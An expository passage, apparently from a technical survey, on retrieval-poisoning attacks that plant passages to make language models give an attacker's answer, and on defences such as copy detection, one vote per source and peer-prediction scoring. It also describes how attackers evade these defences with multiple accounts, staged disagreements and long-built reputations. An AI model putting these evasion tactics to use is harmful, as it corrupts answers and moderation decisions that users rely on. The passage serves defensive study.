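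On the full set of questions, Lee and Kim tested five models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters where the size is public. With the same mix of passages, the models gave the attacker's answer 16% to 22% of the time, and their rate of correct answers fell from 31–47% without an attack to 12–19%. Qwen2.5 72B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both gave the attacker's answer on about 21% of questions, but Qwen2.5 72B refused to answer 36% of questions and GPT-OSS-120B refused about 20%. Part of that difference arose because a limit on output length cut off many of GPT-OSS-120B's responses, which the program then counted as wrong answers.

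When a reranker chose the ten passages, about four of the six planted texts reached the model on average. This was an easy test for the attacker, because Lee and Kim put the planted texts directly into the reranker's list of candidates, bypassing the first search. In a manual check of 100 groups of six, only 76 had all six texts clearly supporting the wrong answer, and attacks with those groups succeeded slightly more often.

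### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Independent sources seldom make the same unusual mistake, so a shared one suggests copying. Filters that compare texts miss this clue, but Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, use it to find websites that copy from one another. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and only the first source gets all five right. The fourth and fifth copy from the third and add a few errors of their own, so a plain vote is wrong about three researchers.

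Dong and colleagues compare the probability of two sources' answers if one copies from the other with their probability if neither does. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate of an independent source, $n$ the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and $C$ the share of a copier's answers that it copies. A shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by $C/(1-\epsilon) + 1 - C$, a shared wrong answer multiplies them by $Cn/\epsilon + 1 - C$, and a disagreement multiplies them by $1 - C$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, $n = 10$ and $C = 0.8$, those factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2.

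In the example, the third and fourth sources share two correct and three wrong answers. If 10% of source pairs involve copying, the probability that one of these two copied from the other is over 99.9%. The first two sources share three correct answers and disagree on two, so their probability of copying is less than 1%. The method then gives copiers' votes less weight. If the fourth and fifth sources each copy from the third, their votes count for 0.2 each. The three sources then have 1.4 votes together and are outvoted wherever the two independent sources agree.

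The correct answers are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating them and estimating which sources copy. Alternating takes time, and Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that allowing for copying can make the search for correct answers take 10 to 100 times as long.

Shared mistakes are a weaker clue in a moderation library. With only two labels, there is one possible wrong answer, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds by 4.2 instead of 40.2. The method also needs sources that have judged many of the same posts, but a library may store only one verdict per post. An attacker with several accounts can hide the link between them by making them disagree on posts that don't matter to the attack. With two labels at these settings, one such disagreement more than cancels one shared mistake.

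### Why wording cannot settle the origin

Wording does not reliably show whether reports are independent, since independent sources may agree word for word and copies may look completely different. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule based only on the reports can be correct both when they are independent and when one is a copy. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, give the same label, and both labels were equally likely beforehand. The label is correct with probability 0.70 if one report is a copy, and 0.845 if the reports are independent. The system receives the same two reports either way, so the probability it assigns must be off by at least 0.072 in one of the cases.

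Despite this argument, similarity can still be useful, because similar texts may often share an origin in practice. But a system that relies on similarity needs some reason to expect that similar texts will share an origin when an attacker writes them.

Bara also opposes treating all reports from one source as a single report. A second reading of a document can correct errors in the first, so it adds information, though less than a new document would. In Bara's model, the effective sample size is the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the reports from one source, and $\rho$ is the share of a report's error variance that is common to all reports from that source.

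To test this, Bara had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate total revenue. The task produces a number rather than a label, but it allowed Bara to vary the number of reports and the number of sources separately. One rule treated the reports as independent and computed intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. With one memo per company, the intervals contained it 94.0% of the time for one report but only 26.3% for 32. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, the intervals contained it 92.7% of the time.

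A rule that took into account which reports shared a memo did better, at 85.0% to 94.0%, but still fell short because the model tended to repeat its reading errors, which had a correlation of 0.72. With that correlation and Bara's other estimates, 32 readings of one memo are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reports.

Another experiment changed the wording of the explanations attached to the estimates, but not the estimates, and gave four reports per company to a filter that groups similar explanations. Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.4. Quadrupling the true number of sources raised it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. When wording conflicted with origin, the filter could merge different sources or split a single source, and at every similarity threshold at least one of these error rates was 84.6% or higher. Bara designed the wording to be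 misleading and calls the experiment a stress test, so it doesn't show how often filters fail in ordinary use.

Records of origin can help show whether retrieved items are independent when their wording does not, but attackers can falsify these records, and two sources with separate records may still rely on the same unrecorded report. Simply showing source labels to a language model has little effect. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping these labels in Astute RAG, a system that groups compatible claims before answering, raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.6 overall.

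### One vote per source

If the system knows where each post comes from, it can give every source one vote. Whether this helps depends on how the honest and planted posts are spread among accounts:

| The 11 neighbours | One vote per post | One vote per source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 allowed posts from 4 honest accounts, 7 banned posts from one attacker's account | banned, 7–4 | allowed, 4–1 |
| 4 allowed posts from 4 honest accounts, 7 banned posts from 7 accounts of one attacker | banned, 7–4 | banned, 7–4 |
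| 8 allowed posts from one honest moderator, 3 banned posts from 3 accounts of one attacker | allowed, 8–3 | banned, 3–1 |

In the first row, the attacker loses because all seven posts share an account. In the second, the attacker avoids this by opening six more accounts. In the third, the rule makes the attack easier because it discards seven of the honest moderator's eight votes and none of the attacker's.

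Applying the rule after retrieval also wastes places among the k retrieved posts. In the first row, the attacker's seven posts count as one vote, but they have already displaced honest posts. The system can avoid this by retrieving the k nearest sources, with each source represented by its post closest to the query. An attacker who controls $e$ sources can then change at most $e$ votes, however many posts each source contains. The vote-gap theorem applies with sources in place of stored examples. If 11 sources vote 8 to 3, the label tolerates up to two corrupt sources.

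That guarantee depends on how hard it is to become a source. An attacker can easily create three accounts on a platform where anyone can register with an email address, but gaining control of three sources is much harder if every source is a moderator whom the company has hired and trained. An operator could count only verified sources, or treat all accounts younger than a month as a single source, though either rule would ignore some honest newcomers.

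The effective sample size is a compromise between counting posts and counting sources. With $\rho = 0.3$, seven posts from one account count for 2.5 votes and eight for 2.6, and no account can exceed 3.3. The four honest accounts in the first row still win, by 4 to 2.5. The moderator in the third row still loses, but only by 3 to 2.6. Neither this discount nor one vote per source protects against an attacker who uses a new account for each post.

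### Weights from past reliability

A system can also give more weight to sources that have been right before, but copying can corrupt these weights if the system has no independent record of what was right. In the example with five sources, Dong and colleagues point out that a method that ignores copying would rate the third and fourth sources as the most accurate, because they agree with the majority they helped create. Their votes would then count for more, making the false answers harder to overturn.

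Kohli tried weighting the nine judges by accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. An attacker can also earn a high weight by labelling easy posts correctly for months before using the account on the post they are targeting.

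In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) score sources without using known correct answers. Their method draws a list of claims from the other sources' documents and has a language model decide whether each source supports or contradicts each claim. Two sources gain points when they take the same position on the same claim, and lose points when their positions on two different claims match. The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the content.

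Suppose half the claims are true. Two honest, well-informed sources always agree on the same claim, and their answers on two different claims match half the time, so their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that contradict every claim also always agree on the same claim, but their answers on different claims always match too, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with four sources that contradicted every claim, one that tried to manipulate the model, and a few truthful ones. The description of the experiment mentions two truthful sources, but the results list three. For comparison, they also scored each source by how often it agreed with the majority of the others:

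| | Majority scoring | Peer-prediction scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful sources | −0.28 to −0.21 | about 0.03 |
| Manipulative source | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Four sources that contradict everything | 0.93 to 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Correct final answers after filtering | 9.5% | 74.2% |

Without any filtering, 7.7% of the final answers were correct. Majority scoring barely improved on that because the four coordinated sources formed the majority, so the other sources were judged against them. The majority formula printed in the paper is a share of agreements, which cannot produce the negative scores in the table. The program must have used a different scale, but the ranking is still clear.

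Peer prediction could easily detect the four sources because they ignored the content of the claims, but Sybil items that support a specific false story respond to that content. The method's proof assumes that sources err independently and that, on average, their positions are informative about the truth. A large enough group of Sybil items violates both assumptions. Suppose three sources are honest and five coordinated sources state the opposite of the truth on every claim. Each false source scores +0.5 with each of its four allies and −0.5 with each of the three honest sources, so it averages +0.07. Each honest source has two allies and five opponents, so it averages −0.21. Any cutoff between those two averages keeps all five false sources and discards the three honest ones.
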